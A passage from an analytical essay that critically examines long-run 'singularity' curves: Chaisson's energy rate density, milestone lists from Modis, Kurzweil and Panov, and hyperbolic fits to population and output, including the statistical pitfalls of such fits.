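Chaisson nevertheless expects the overall curve to keep rising. In *Internalizing Null Extraterrestrial "Signals"* (2014), he predicts that when one kind of system levels off, another will take over, perhaps a combination of people and machines. That is possible, but as with Kurzweil's chain of paradigms, the later curves would also have to be steeper for the rise to accelerate, and Chaisson's data don't show why they would be.

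### Metabolic rates across life

The biological part of the curve has the most data and has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Life's Energy and Information*, Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020) traced the lowest plant value to an error. Chaisson had divided the energy captured by all the world's plants by their total mass and used the result for protists. Most of that mass is wood, which uses almost no energy.

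Floating ocean algae, which have no wood, capture about 100 billion tons of carbon a year, though their living mass contains only 1.3 billion tons of it. Makarieva and colleagues calculated that this takes about 10 watts per kilogram, or 100,000 erg per second per gram. That is a hundred times Chaisson's figure for protists and five times his figure for maize. With this correction, the plant series starts at its highest point instead of its lowest. Chaisson's papers predate the criticism, so they contain no reply to it.

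The same critics drew on a larger survey that Makarieva and other colleagues had published in 2008. The survey covered 3,006 species and used the lowest available metabolic rate per unit of mass for each, according to BioNumbers' *Mass-specific metabolic rates q across life*, an entry in a Harvard database. Average rates differed only 30-fold between groups of organisms, although body mass varied by a factor of 10^20.

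This similarity was surprising because, among closely related species, metabolic rate per gram usually falls as size increases, roughly as mass^(−1/4). An animal 10,000 times as heavy as a relative therefore uses about a tenth as much energy per gram. If that rule held across all of life, the average rates of the smallest and largest organisms would differ by a factor of 4,000 to 65,000. *Linking scaling laws* (Hatton, 2019) also found little trend in metabolic rate per gram across the eukaryotes, which include all plants and animals.

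Chaisson accepts that the range is narrow. The disagreement is about whether the values within it rise in evolutionary order, and bacteria are a serious problem for that idea. *Thermodynamic properties of microorganisms* lists resting rates of about 5 watts per kilogram for the gut bacterium *E. coli* and 22 for *Bacillus cereus*. A resting person uses 1.25 watts per kilogram and a human brain 15. Growing bacteria can use several thousand, according to Makarieva and colleagues, more than the 747 in flight.

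One step in the ranking, from cold-blooded to warm-blooded animals, holds up well. Warm-blooded animals use far more energy per gram than cold-blooded ones of similar size. Measurements of 50 vertebrate species at comparable levels of activity gave averages of 9,000 erg per second per gram for reptiles, 56,000 for mammals and 78,000 for birds.

Makarieva and colleagues accept this but interpret it differently. They think life works best at 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, and that cold-blooded animals fell below that range as they evolved larger bodies. Warm blood then brought large animals back into it. On this view, the increase was a recovery rather than part of a continuing rise. As evidence that a low rate is a handicap, they note that lizard populations use less than a tenth as much energy as mammal populations on continents, but about as much on islands, where lizards face fewer mammals.

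Even a single animal's place in the ranking can change widely within a day. A hovering hummingbird uses up to eight times as much energy as a resting one, and a sleeping hummingbird uses about a third as much as a resting one. Its energy rate density can therefore vary about 24-fold in a day, though its body stays the same.

Chaisson replies that outliers are normal in nature and that only a few systems should fall exactly on his curves. This is reasonable for moderate scatter, but bacteria are too numerous and too old to count as outliers. He also argues that birds, flying insects and aircraft have high values because operating in three dimensions is a complex task. That explanation fits birds but not fish, which also move in three dimensions and have some of the lowest values of any animal.

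A simpler interpretation is that energy rate density measures how fast a system runs. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, 2023) found that energy use per gram correlates closely with how quickly living matter replaces its carbon. Life in the open ocean replaces its carbon about 8.5 times a year, while microbes deep in the seabed take about a century to replace theirs once.

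### What counts as the system?

The 19 trillion watts that people use come to about 2,600 watts per person, of which the body uses only 130. The other 95% flows through power stations, vehicles, furnaces and appliances, but Chaisson divides the whole amount by the mass of people's bodies. This gives society a far higher energy rate density than any single person.

The result is far lower if we include the mass of buildings, roads and machines, which together weigh roughly a trillion tons. Dividing 19 trillion watts by that mass gives about 0.02 watts per kilogram, or 190 erg per second per gram, which is lower than the value for any plant in Chaisson's table.

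Chaisson defends leaving infrastructure out of society's mass by comparing society to an ant colony, whose essence he says is the ants, not their tunnels. He adds that we don't count the body's mass when we calculate a brain's energy rate density. But the brain's 20 watts flow through the brain itself, whereas most of society's power never passes through a human body.

He also doesn't apply the rule consistently. His lower figure for the Milky Way includes its dark matter, which gives off no light, and his figure for protists includes wood. Makarieva and colleagues compare counting wood to counting the nest when measuring a bird's metabolism, or buildings when measuring civilization's energy use. Including inactive material in the total would rank society below plants, while excluding it would raise the value for plants.

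The energy rate density of AI hardware also depends mostly on where we draw the boundary. One version of NVIDIA's H100 is a card that draws up to 350 watts and weighs about 1.2 kilograms, which comes to 290 watts per kilogram. The main piece of silicon on the card weighs less than two grams and uses most of the power, so its value is probably above 100,000 watts per kilogram. A whole rack of newer chips, including its frame, cables and cooling, comes to 86 watts per kilogram.

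### Efficiency can look like decline

Energy rate density includes wasted energy, so it is a poor measure of progress in any technology that improves mainly by becoming more efficient, as Chaisson's own figures for computers show.

| Computer | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1940s | 6.4 |
| UNIVAC, 1950s | 9.5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 32 |
| Desktop computer, 1990 | 20 |
| MacBook laptop, early 2010s | 28 |
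| iPhone 4, while charging | About 30 |

He writes that the rise "generally parallels Moore's law" and may be the reason for it. But energy rate density hardly changed between the Cray-1 and the iPhone. By his account, the phone was about 100 times as fast as a Cray and 20,000 times cheaper, so computing per dollar rose about two-million-fold, or 21 doublings.

These figures include the energy that society immediately wastes, which Chaisson estimates is about two-thirds of the energy it uses. If engineers eliminated all that waste without changing anything people do, society's energy rate density would fall from about 50 watts per kilogram to 17.

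He answers that efficiency often leads people to use more energy. People drive fuel-efficient cars more because the cars cost less to run, and efficient industries make more goods. This rebound can offset some or all of the savings, but it concerns society's total energy use. It doesn't raise the car's energy rate density or explain why using more energy should count as progress in itself.

Makarieva and colleagues regard society's high energy use as a warning sign. Nuclear explosions have a far higher energy rate density than any city, but nobody considers them orderly. Most of the energy that people use comes from fossil fuels, which will run out, whereas life as a whole produces and breaks down organic matter at nearly equal rates. A high energy rate density can therefore come from using up a stored supply quickly. This doesn't show that collapse is likely, because people can switch to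 other energy sources.

### Energy use per person

Energy use per person avoids several of these problems. It follows one species, it doesn't depend on the choice of mass, and its recent figures come from statistics instead of estimates for a whole class of systems. The table uses the daily figures in Chaisson's study of society, which count food as well as fuel.

| Society | Date | Kilocalories per person per day | Doubling time since the previous row |
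|---|---|---|---|
| Australopithecines (early human relatives) | 3 million years ago | 2,000 | – |
| Hunter-gatherers | 300,000 years ago | 4,000 | 2.7 million years |
| Farmers | 10,000 years ago | 12,000 | 180,000 years |
| Industrial societies | 200 years ago | 35,000 | 6,300 years |
| World average | Early 2010s | 55,000 | 310 years |

Energy use per person clearly accelerated over this period. The early figures are rough, but errors of a factor of two would not change that. The last doubling time is probably too long, because it compares the first industrial countries with the whole modern world, including its poorest regions.

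The form of the acceleration is much less certain. Chaisson plotted these societies on two logarithmic axes, counting years back from the present, and described the straight line through them as exponential growth. A straight line on these axes indicates hyperbolic growth with a singularity today, but he counted back from today only for convenience, so the line is not evidence of a singularity.

The acceleration did not last. Chaisson gives a world average of 55,000 kilocalories per person a day for both 1970 and the early 2010s, though he says energy use per person is still rising. Energy statistics show that world energy use per person rose by about a quarter between 1973 and 2023, or less than 0.5% a year, after growing by more than 3% a year in the late 1960s.

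Energy use per person has fallen in rich countries. The average American used about 12 kilowatts in the late 1970s and about 9.3 kilowatts in 2023, while US income per person roughly doubled. In western Europe and Japan, energy use per person grew more slowly after the 1970s and has declined since the 2000s. Part of the decline reflects factories moving abroad, since these figures leave out the energy used to make imported goods. Better engines, insulation and lighting also contributed, as did a shift from heavy industry to services.

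The United States has spent more than forty years getting richer while using less energy per person, which is awkward for Chaisson's view that a technological civilization must keep increasing its energy use per person to survive. He expects energy use per person to keep growing as poorer countries develop and people need more air conditioning. Development could raise the world average a great deal, because the world would use nearly four times as much energy if everyone used as much as the average American. But that growth would come from catching up, and it would slow as poorer countries got closer to the American level.

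Even steady growth in total energy use would eventually run into a physical limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Chaisson calculates that if the use of nonrenewable energy grew by 2% a year, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 3°C in 280 years. He recommends solar power because sunlight warms the planet whether or not people use it. But switching to solar power would only postpone the limit. After about 440 years of 2% annual growth, civilization would be using energy as fast as the Earth absorbs it from sunlight, and accelerating growth would reach that point sooner.

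## Can milestones from the origin of life to the internet be put on one curve?

Milestones from the origin of life to the internet fall close to a single curve that reaches infinity this century. But the curve is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, because anyone who covers recent history in more detail than ancient history will get much the same curve. A milestone curve depends on which events its compiler picks at least as heavily as Chaisson's cosmic curve depends on which systems he compares.

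Analysts calculate a rate of progress from a list of milestones by dividing one by the time between each milestone and the next. For example, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis dates the industrial revolution to 1777 and modern physics to 1900. The gap is 123 years, so the rate in 1777 was one milestone per 123 years, or about 0.8 per century. This calculation treats all milestones, such as the first cells and the steam engine, as equally important.

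### How Modis, Kurzweil and Panov compiled their lists

*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combines 13 lists of milestones, which together contain 302 dates. One list is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Others come from a museum, an encyclopedia, several books on human origins and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, and Modis wrote one himself. He grouped the dates into clusters and used the peak of each cluster as the date of one "canonical" milestone. This produced 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

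Kurzweil used the same material in *The Singularity Is Near*. One of his charts combines 15 lists, another shows Modis's canonical milestones, and a third uses a separate list that ends with the personal computer. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev could not find the source of the dates on that third list.

In 2003, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a list of 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. The table compares some of his entries with Modis's.

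| Milestone | Modis, years before 2000 | Panov, years before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Cambrian explosion (rapid spread of new animal forms) | 430 million | 590–510 million |
| Extinction of the dinosaurs | 55 million | 66 million |
| Stone tools | 2.2 million | 2.0–1.6 million |
| Use of fire | 325,000 | 700,000–600,000 |
| Cave and rock art | 35,800 | 40,000 |
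| Writing | 4,907 | 6,000–5,000 |
| Printing press | 539 | 570–470 |
| Steam power | 223 | 190–180 |
| Nuclear energy and the transistor (Modis); information revolution (Panov) | 50 | 70 |
| Internet (Modis); collapse of the communist bloc (Panov) | 5 | 30 |

Each of Modis's dates is an average over a cluster of events, so the dates are less precise than they look. This averaging puts the extinction of the dinosaurs 11 million years too late.

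### A hyperbola that ends in the 2020s

Korotayev fitted a formula to Modis's canonical milestones:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year and 2029 is the singularity date. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around 29 CE. It matches many individual gaps well. For 1777 it gives a gap of 123 years, the same as in Modis's list, and for 1950 it gives 38 years, compared with 45 in the list.

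Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential. Korotayev showed that an exponential curve explains only 28% of the variation in the rates, while a hyperbola explains 99.9%. However, a close fit is easy to get when the rates differ by a factor of a hundred million. For Panov's list, the formula for the rate is 1.886/(2027 − t), where t is the year. Both singularity dates are close to the one von Foerster's group found for population. Korotayev believes that a simple law has governed evolution on Earth for billions of years. He interprets the singularity date as the point after which progress will gradually slow down, and does not expect progress to become infinite.

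Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) cite these formulas in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, but they got different singularity dates when they fitted the lists themselves. Their date is 2058, give or take 18 years, for the canonical milestones and 2016 for Panov's list. They warn that the result depends strongly on where a list ends.

Part of the difference arises because Bellina and colleagues mistakenly counted Modis's dates back from 2020 instead of 2000, which put the internet in 2015 and nuclear energy in 1970. With the right starting year, their singularity date for the canonical milestones is 2038. They also switched two of Modis's labels, so that agriculture appears 11,000 years ago and techniques for starting fire 19,200 years ago. The switch doesn't affect the fit, which uses only the dates.

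### A model in which new things combine old ones

Bellina and colleagues wanted to explain the hyperbola as well as fit it. They used the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of existing things.

Suppose that a single element leads to something new with probability α, a pair with probability α², a group of three with probability α³, and so on. Three elements give three singles, three pairs and one group of three. If α is 0.5, these produce 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125 = 2.375 new things on average. In general, M elements produce an average of (1 + α)^M − 1 new things, so each additional element multiplies the output by about 1 + α.

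If the elements are milestones, the rate of progress is approximately

rate = ν·(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each milestone raises the rate, so the next one arrives sooner and raises it again. When time is continuous, the rate therefore rises along a hyperbola, as population does in von Foerster's equation.

The fitted value of α, the fraction by which each new milestone should raise the rate, is 0.67 for the canonical milestones and 0.84 for Panov's list. But in the lists, the rate roughly doubles with each canonical milestone and rises about 2.7-fold with each of Panov's. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous formula can give the wrong number of milestones when the gaps between them are long.

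In the discrete version of the model, time moves in fixed steps, such as a year. Each step adds a finite number of new things, so the total grows explosively but stays finite after any number of steps, and there is no singularity date. In the continuous version, every new thing immediately starts producing others, so infinitely many rounds of growth fit into a finite time. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the singularity comes from treating time as continuous and has no counterpart in the real world.

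Discrete steps of fixed length would remove the singularity, but the forecasts use shrinking steps. Each step lasts as long as the current gap between milestones, and the gaps are 45, 30, 20 and 13 years, each about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many such gaps add up to only 133 years. If the sequence starts with nuclear energy in 1950, the milestones would still become infinitely frequent by about 2083. The discrete forecast therefore only postpones the singularity by 45 years.

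The model also suits inventions better than milestones, because an engineer can combine a wheel with an engine, but events such as the Cambrian explosion and the fall of Rome can't be combined in this way. Bellina and colleagues included every possible combination because they knew of no specific mechanism that produces milestones. If the acceleration is real, combination could explain why it follows a hyperbola, but the model is not further evidence that the acceleration is real.

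Patents are a better test of the idea because patent offices record each one when they grant it, so the count doesn't depend on what people remember later. In the same paper, the number of US patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and then roughly exponentially, with no sign of a singularity or of the acceleration seen in the milestone lists. Patent counts also depend on laws and the size of the economy, so they are an imperfect measure of progress.

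### The same curve from a history that never sped up

Suppose someone in the year 2000 lists eight events that happened 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. Each event is half as far from the present as the one before, so the gap between an event and the next is half the event's distance from the present. The rate is one divided by the gap, or 2/(2000 − t) for an event in year t. This is nearly the formula that Korotayev fitted, and its singularity date is the year the person made the list.

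Events that happen at a constant pace can still produce such a list. If one notable event happened every 50 years for 6,400 years, there were 64 between 6,400 and 3,200 years ago, 32 in the next 1,600 years, and so on down to one between 100 and 50 years ago. A compiler who keeps one event from each of these periods gets a perfect hyperbola.

The table shows what happens if a second compiler, living in 1500, chooses events in the same way.

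| Years before the compiler's time | Gap to next event | Events per 1,000 years | Date, compiler in 2000 | Date, compiler in 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 years | 0.31 | 4400 BCE | 4900 BCE |
| 3,200 | 1,600 years | 0.63 | 1200 BCE | 1700 BCE |
| 1,600 | 800 years | 1.25 | 400 CE | 100 BCE |
| 800 | 400 years | 2.5 | 1200 | 700 |
| 400 | 200 years | 5 | 1600 | 1100 |
| 200 | 100 years | 10 | 1800 | 1300 |
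| 100 | 50 years | 20 | 1900 | 1400 |
| 50 | – | – | 1950 | 1450 |

The compiler in 1500 would find that progress had been accelerating for thousands of years and would become infinite in 1500. The two compilers would also disagree about the year 1400, for which the formula from 1500 gives one milestone every 50 years and the formula from 2000 gives one every 300. A European scholar in 1500 might well have listed the fall of Constantinople in 1453, which is not among Modis's 28 milestones.

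If each milestone is a fraction r as far from the present as the one before, the rate of milestones is 1/(1 − r) divided by the distance from the present. Korotayev's numerators of 2.054 and 1.886 correspond to r values of 0.51 and 0.47, so each milestone is about half as far from the present as the one before. That ratio mainly reflects how many events the compiler decided to list. Listing twice as many over the same period would raise r to about 0.71 and the numerator to about 3.4.

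The singularity dates fitted to the real lists fall a few decades after the lists were made. Compilers hesitate to call a recent event a milestone, so the lists stop getting denser some decades before the compilers' own time, which pushes the fitted date later.

Even if this argument is right, history may have accelerated. World population and output clearly grew faster after 1800 than before. But a milestone curve would look much the same with or without acceleration, so it can't add much to that evidence.

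The same shape can appear in reverse when events cluster near the start of a period. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, found that development after the Big Bang slowed in proportion to the time elapsed. Physicists have independent support for that pattern because they can calculate how fast the early universe cooled, but nobody has a comparable theory to predict when the printing press or the internet should have arrived.

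### How the lists came to be denser near the present

In a passage headed "Playing the Devil's Advocate", Modis raised the possibility that there had been no acceleration. People remember fewer events the further back they look, and he wrote that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and should have been included, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

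Modis (2025) answered the objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the most important milestones are likely to be remembered however old they are. He added that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for anything of the highest importance to have been forgotten. This reply addresses whether old events are missing from the list, but not whether all the recent ones belong on it. It also means that the forecasts rest mainly on about 500 years of a curve that covers 700,000.

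Besides forgetting, another cause is that the lists change subject as they approach the present. They begin with galaxies, continue with life on Earth, then narrow to apes and humans, and end with the technology of a few rich countries. Three of Modis's 13 lists, with 60 entries between them, cover only the evolution of humans and other primates. One of the three contains only human species and our close extinct relatives, from 4.4 million to 100,000 years ago. An equally detailed list for beetles would contain many entries from the age of the dinosaurs.

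The format of a list can matter as much as its subject. Sagan's list is the only one of the 13 that covers the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century and came with its own dates. One second in his calendar stands for about 475 years, and he described roughly what happened in each of the last few seconds. His last 11 entries, from the first Egyptian dynasties to space travel, are therefore 400 to 500 years apart, so the most complete list shows no acceleration over the last 5,000 years. This even spacing is an artifact of his method, and the acceleration in the other lists may likewise be an artifact of how they were compiled.

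Merging events into milestones also shapes the curve. Modis sorted his 302 dates into periods that get longer toward the past, and he chose their lengths so that each would contain one cluster. If each period yields one milestone, the gaps between milestones must also get longer toward the past.

The rule for what counts as one milestone changes over the course of the list. One milestone combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, insects and reptiles, which together span some 200 million years. Another combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA. If these were counted separately, at 1945, 1947 and 1953, the gaps would be two and six years, while Korotayev's formula gives a gap of about 40 years for that time. Merging recent events therefore keeps the curve from rising even faster, and the compiler decides how much to merge.

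The most recent milestones affect the singularity date most and have the least support. Modis found that only his own list and Sagan's dealt with the twentieth century, and the milestones of 1950 and 1995 come from Modis's list alone. Bellina and colleagues' method divides the length of the last gap between milestones by 0.513 and adds the result to 1950 to get the singularity date. That date is 2038 when the list ends with the internet in 1995, but it would be 1999 if the list ended with the personal computer in 1975.

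### Do independent lists agree?

Defenders of the curve answer that one person's biases cannot explain a pattern that several people found separately. Korotayev says that Panov made his list "completely independently of Kurzweil". Nazaretyan (2017) likewise points out in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* that Australian, Russian and American researchers all placed a turning point around the middle of this century.

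The 15 lists behind Kurzweil's charts are not all independent of each other. Modis admitted that only 12 were. Boyer sent his list without dates, and Modis filled them in. Boyer's entries for the first humans and for the "widespread use of stone tools" have the same wording and dates as Sagan's. Two other lists come from chapters of a single book, and Modis wrote that the first 12 lists had influenced his own.

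Panov's list is a better case, since he worked from different sources. He and Modis both include the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion, fire, agriculture, writing, the age of Buddha and the Greeks, the fall of Rome, printing and steam power. This agreement is good evidence that educated people around 2000 had similar ideas about what mattered in history. But both men lived at the end of the twentieth century, so they would share a bias toward seeing that period in the most detail, even if neither had heard of the other.

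The lists agree less well on the singularity date. Korotayev's 2017 slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, give a date of 2004 for Panov's analysis, in which each gap is shorter than the last by a factor of 2.67. Korotayev's own fit to Panov's list gave 2027, and Bellina and colleagues' fit gave 2016. Richard Coren, whose list of 13 transitions also ends with computers, counted his last dates back from 2140. These differences are tiny compared with four billion years, but they matter for a forecast, because 2004 and 2016 have already passed and 2140 is more than a century away.

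Milestone lists from other centuries would be a much stronger test. A list made in 1500 should point to the twenty-first century if a real law governs the pace of history, but to a date near 1500 if the pattern comes from how people select milestones. World population provides a partial parallel. Bellina and colleagues, citing von Foerster's paper, recount that a forecaster in Charlemagne's time would have put the singularity about 300 years ahead, and one in Napoleon's time about 30 years ahead, but both dates passed long ago.

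### Modis's S-curve

Modis does not think the milestones lead to a singularity. He assumes that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He calls this change complexity, but under these assumptions it is just the rate of progress. A milestone's complexity can also be revised later. When Modis decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast, the gap after the internet shortened and the internet's complexity rose.

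Modis plotted this quantity against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 28, instead of against time. On that scale, a hyperbola becomes an exponential curve, because each milestone multiplies the rate by the same factor. He compared the exponential with a bell-shaped curve, which shows how much an S-curve grows at each step. The bell fitted slightly better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, and it peaked around 1990. Modis concluded that change had reached its maximum pace and would slow down. Because an S-curve is symmetrical, he also inferred that the universe was halfway through its life, but 28 dates are weak evidence for that.

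The bend in the curve depends almost entirely on the last gap in Modis's list. The last three gaps are 123, 50 and 45 years. In the exponential fit, each gap is 47% as long as the one before, so the last should have been about 24 years. If the list had ended with the personal computer in 1975, the last gap would have been 25 years, and there would be hardly any sign of a slowdown. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's data can be read either as the first half of an S-curve or as a sequence leading to a singularity.

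The ceiling of an S-curve is also hard to find before growth has clearly slowed. In his 2012 chapter, Modis wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

### How the milestone forecasts have fared

The two curves led to very different forecasts. The table gives the dates from Modis's 2012 chapter, his revised forecast, and Bellina and colleagues' discrete model. The discrete model's dates have been moved back 20 years to correct for the starting year.

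| Forecast | First milestone after the internet | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Modis, 2012) | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 |
| S-curve (Modis, 2012) | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 |
| S-curve with AI as a milestone (Modis, 2025) | 2023 (AI) | 2050–2052 | 2085–2092 |
| Combinatorial model (corrected dates) | 2025 | 2045 | 2058 |

The exponential forecast implied infinite change by about 2022, so it has failed in that form. Modis's update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that no milestone had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018. That finding is less certain than the failure to reach infinite change, because Modis decides what counts as a milestone. A supporter of the forecast could propose the smartphone for 2008 and gene editing or deep learning for around 2015.

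The S-curve predicted the next milestone only moderately well. Modis dates that milestone to 28 years after the internet, while the S-curve had predicted 38 years and the exponential about 13. The combinatorial model, in which progress keeps accelerating, came closest, at 30 years once its dates are corrected. One milestone is too little evidence to choose between the models, especially since Modis picked its date after the fact.

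In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but in the 2025 article he expects it to add slightly more. By his definition, nobody can measure AI's contribution until the next milestone arrives.

For the revised forecast, Modis dropped everything before the use of fire and expanded the rest to 128 events, which he merged into 14 milestones. He wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, and two made suggestions. He got another 25 events from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. These additions are not independent evidence, since the two laureates had already seen his list and ChatGPT was trained on texts that include many earlier timelines.

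Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, adds an argument from population. In his fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak of his complexity curve. That gap is roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. But any two curves with single peaks will have some gap between them, and the date of the complexity peak is partly a forecast. Modis concedes that the match does not prove that one caused the other.

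Modis expects the next milestone around 2050, perhaps a combination of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The combinatorial model predicts one around 2045, so a milestone at about that time would not settle whether progress is slowing. The forecasts differ clearly only for the following milestone, which the combinatorial model puts around 2058 and Modis puts between 2085 and 2092.

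## How could a single curve across all of history be tested?

The best test of a single curve across all of history is whether it predicts data that weren't used to draw it, and does so better than a simple rule, such as assuming that growth continues at its recent rate. Few long-run curves have been tested this way. Most of the evidence for them is that they closely fit past data, which is surprisingly easy to achieve.

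### Joining different quantities

Suppose one quantity grows by 1% a year for two centuries and another grows by 10% a year. Neither accelerates. If an analyst plots the slow one for the first century and the fast one for the second, rescaled so that the lines meet, the combined curve rises 2.7-fold in the first century and almost 14,000-fold in the second. Plotting them in the opposite order would produce an equally large slowdown.

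Hanson's sequence of growth modes contains such a join. Its first speedup, of about 150-fold, comes where the series switches from animal brain size to hunters' output. Hanson concedes that the two are not directly comparable, because a larger brain does not obviously mean more output.

Extending such a curve to computers would add another jump. World output grew by 1.8% a year between 1913 and 1950, while computing per dollar grew by 57% a year in the decade after 1945. Switching from output to computing in 1945 would raise the curve's growth rate about thirtyfold, although output itself never grew faster than about 5% a year for long.

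If a curve switches from one series to another, their growth rates can be compared over a period when both have data. If the rates are similar, the switch distorts the curve little. World population and output grew at similar rates before the nineteenth century, by 0.27% and 0.31% a year between 1500 and 1820. Brain size and output grew at very different rates, as did output and computing.

### What the errors reveal

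No smooth curve passes through every data point, so anyone who claims that a curve fits should also state what they assume about the errors. Roodman complains that most writers on long-run growth don't. They say in effect that y = f(t) + e, where f is their curve and e is the error. If e can be anything, every curve fits. The claim can be tested only if they also specify how the errors behave, for example that the errors average zero and are independent of one another.

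Suppose that at five dates a century apart, a quantity has doubled a total of 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 times. The best-fitting exponential has four doublings per century and gives −2, 2, 6, 10 and 14. It accounts for 92% of the variation, but its errors are +2, −1, −2, −1 and +2, so the data lie above the curve at both ends and below it in the middle. If a longer series showed the same pattern, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Statisticians call this resemblance between errors at neighboring dates serial correlation, and it is often a sign that the curve is the wrong shape.

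This partly answers Garfinkel's objection that a regression like Kremer's would also give a positive B for a population that stood still until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year. B would be positive, but the fitted growth rates would be too high before 1700, too low just after it and too high again toward the end. Errors that follow such a pattern are not independent, and Roodman pointed out in reply that Kremer had checked whether his were.

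Serial correlation also makes a data set less informative than its size suggests. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 50 observations give about as precise an estimate of an average as three independent ones. Hanson's output series has 54 data points, and he reports that the main errors in his fit look like fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Errors that persist for centuries are not independent, so the series provides less evidence than 54 independent points would.

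The right curve can also leave correlated errors, because the effects of real shocks last, as when a plague lowers population for generations. To account for this, one can include lasting shocks in the model and then check the remaining errors, as Roodman did. He tested whether outcomes were spread evenly across the predicted range and whether they were independent. The two versions of his model that use yearly data after 1950 failed both tests. His preferred version passed the first, though he suspects only because it uses fewer data points.

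### The date that straightens the line

Because a plot of hyperbolic growth counts back from the singularity date, the analyst who chooses that date also chooses the horizontal axis.

Suppose a quantity is 1 in 1800, 2 in 1900 and 8 in 2000. It could have grown at one constant rate in the first century and at twice that rate in the second, rather than along a hyperbola. Counted back from 2062, the three dates are about 262, 162 and 62 years away. The time left shrinks by a factor of 1.62 in the first century and 1.62², or 2.62, in the second, while the quantity grows by a factor of 2 and then 2², or 4. The three points therefore lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a date that produces such a line can be found for any three points that show acceleration.

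More data points constrain the date, but often only loosely. Johansen and Sornette found that a direct fit was "highly degenerate", meaning many different curves had almost the same error. So they fixed the date in advance and checked whether the plot was straight. For population, they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three captured the acceleration. Later dates fit recent data better but older data worse.

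A plain hyperbolic curve fitted to population, with the date at which it reaches infinity allowed to vary, gave 2078. Adding a wave whose peaks come closer together as that date approaches cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size, but brought the formula to seven adjustable numbers. The best fit with the wave gave 2056, and the second best gave 2079.

Fits to world output differ even more. The earliest date comes from *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (Nielsen, 2016), which plots 1 divided by output, much as Yakovenko did for population.

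| Source | Years of output data | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | 1000–1955 | 1972 |
| Hanson | 2,000,000 BCE–2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, using De Long's series | 10,000 BCE–2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman, using his own series | 10,000 BCE–2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, using his own series | 10,000 BCE–2019 | 2047 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 700–2018 | 2048 |
| Johansen and Sornette | 1–1998 | 2052 |

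The last date, 2052 give or take ten years, is the least direct because Johansen and Sornette estimated it mainly from population. For output, they plotted the data against three dates chosen in advance, 2040, 2050 and 2060. They also treated the logarithm of output as the quantity that grows hyperbolically, so their curve for output itself rises far more steeply near its date than the other curves do.

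Part of the disagreement comes from B, the exponent in the growth law. Nielsen assumed that B is 1, and Bellina and colleagues assumed that it is 0.5. Neither estimated B from the data. The time left until the singularity is 1/(B × growth rate), so at a growth rate of 4% a year, it is 25 years if B is 1 and 50 years if B is 0.5.

Nielsen also fitted separate hyperbolas to regions. Their singularity dates include 1897 for the former Soviet Union, 1929 for western Europe and 2040 for Asia. Africa has two curves, one until about 1820 with a singularity in 2473 and one afterward with a singularity in 1972. These regional curves can't all hold along with the world curve, because world output becomes infinite as soon as any region's does. Nielsen answers that each region left its curve before the singularity date, the former Soviet Union by at least 27 years. In that case, the curves describe selected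 stretches of the past and don't indicate when a stretch will end.

### Where the data end

The estimated singularity date also depends on the last year of data. Bellina and colleagues describe how a forecast from Charlemagne's time would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and one from Napoleon's time 30 years ahead. Those forecasts would mean dates of about 1100 and 1840.

These figures are hard to reconcile with von Foerster's equation, in which the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the growth rate. A singularity 30 years away requires growth of more than 3% a year. Population grew by about 0.27% a year between 1500 and 1820, which implies a singularity about 370 years after the middle of that period, near 2030. The 300 and 30 years make more sense as the number of years by which the two forecasts would have missed 2026. If so, the example shows that the estimate became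 more accurate as data accumulated.

Population growth after 1960 is better evidence that the end point matters. World population grew 2.1% a year in 1968, about 1.6% in 1990 and about half its peak rate in 2020. The same equation puts the singularity in 2016 using the 1968 rate, in 2052 or 2053 using the 1990 rate, and around 2115 using the 2020 rate, so the predicted date became about a century later in 52 years.

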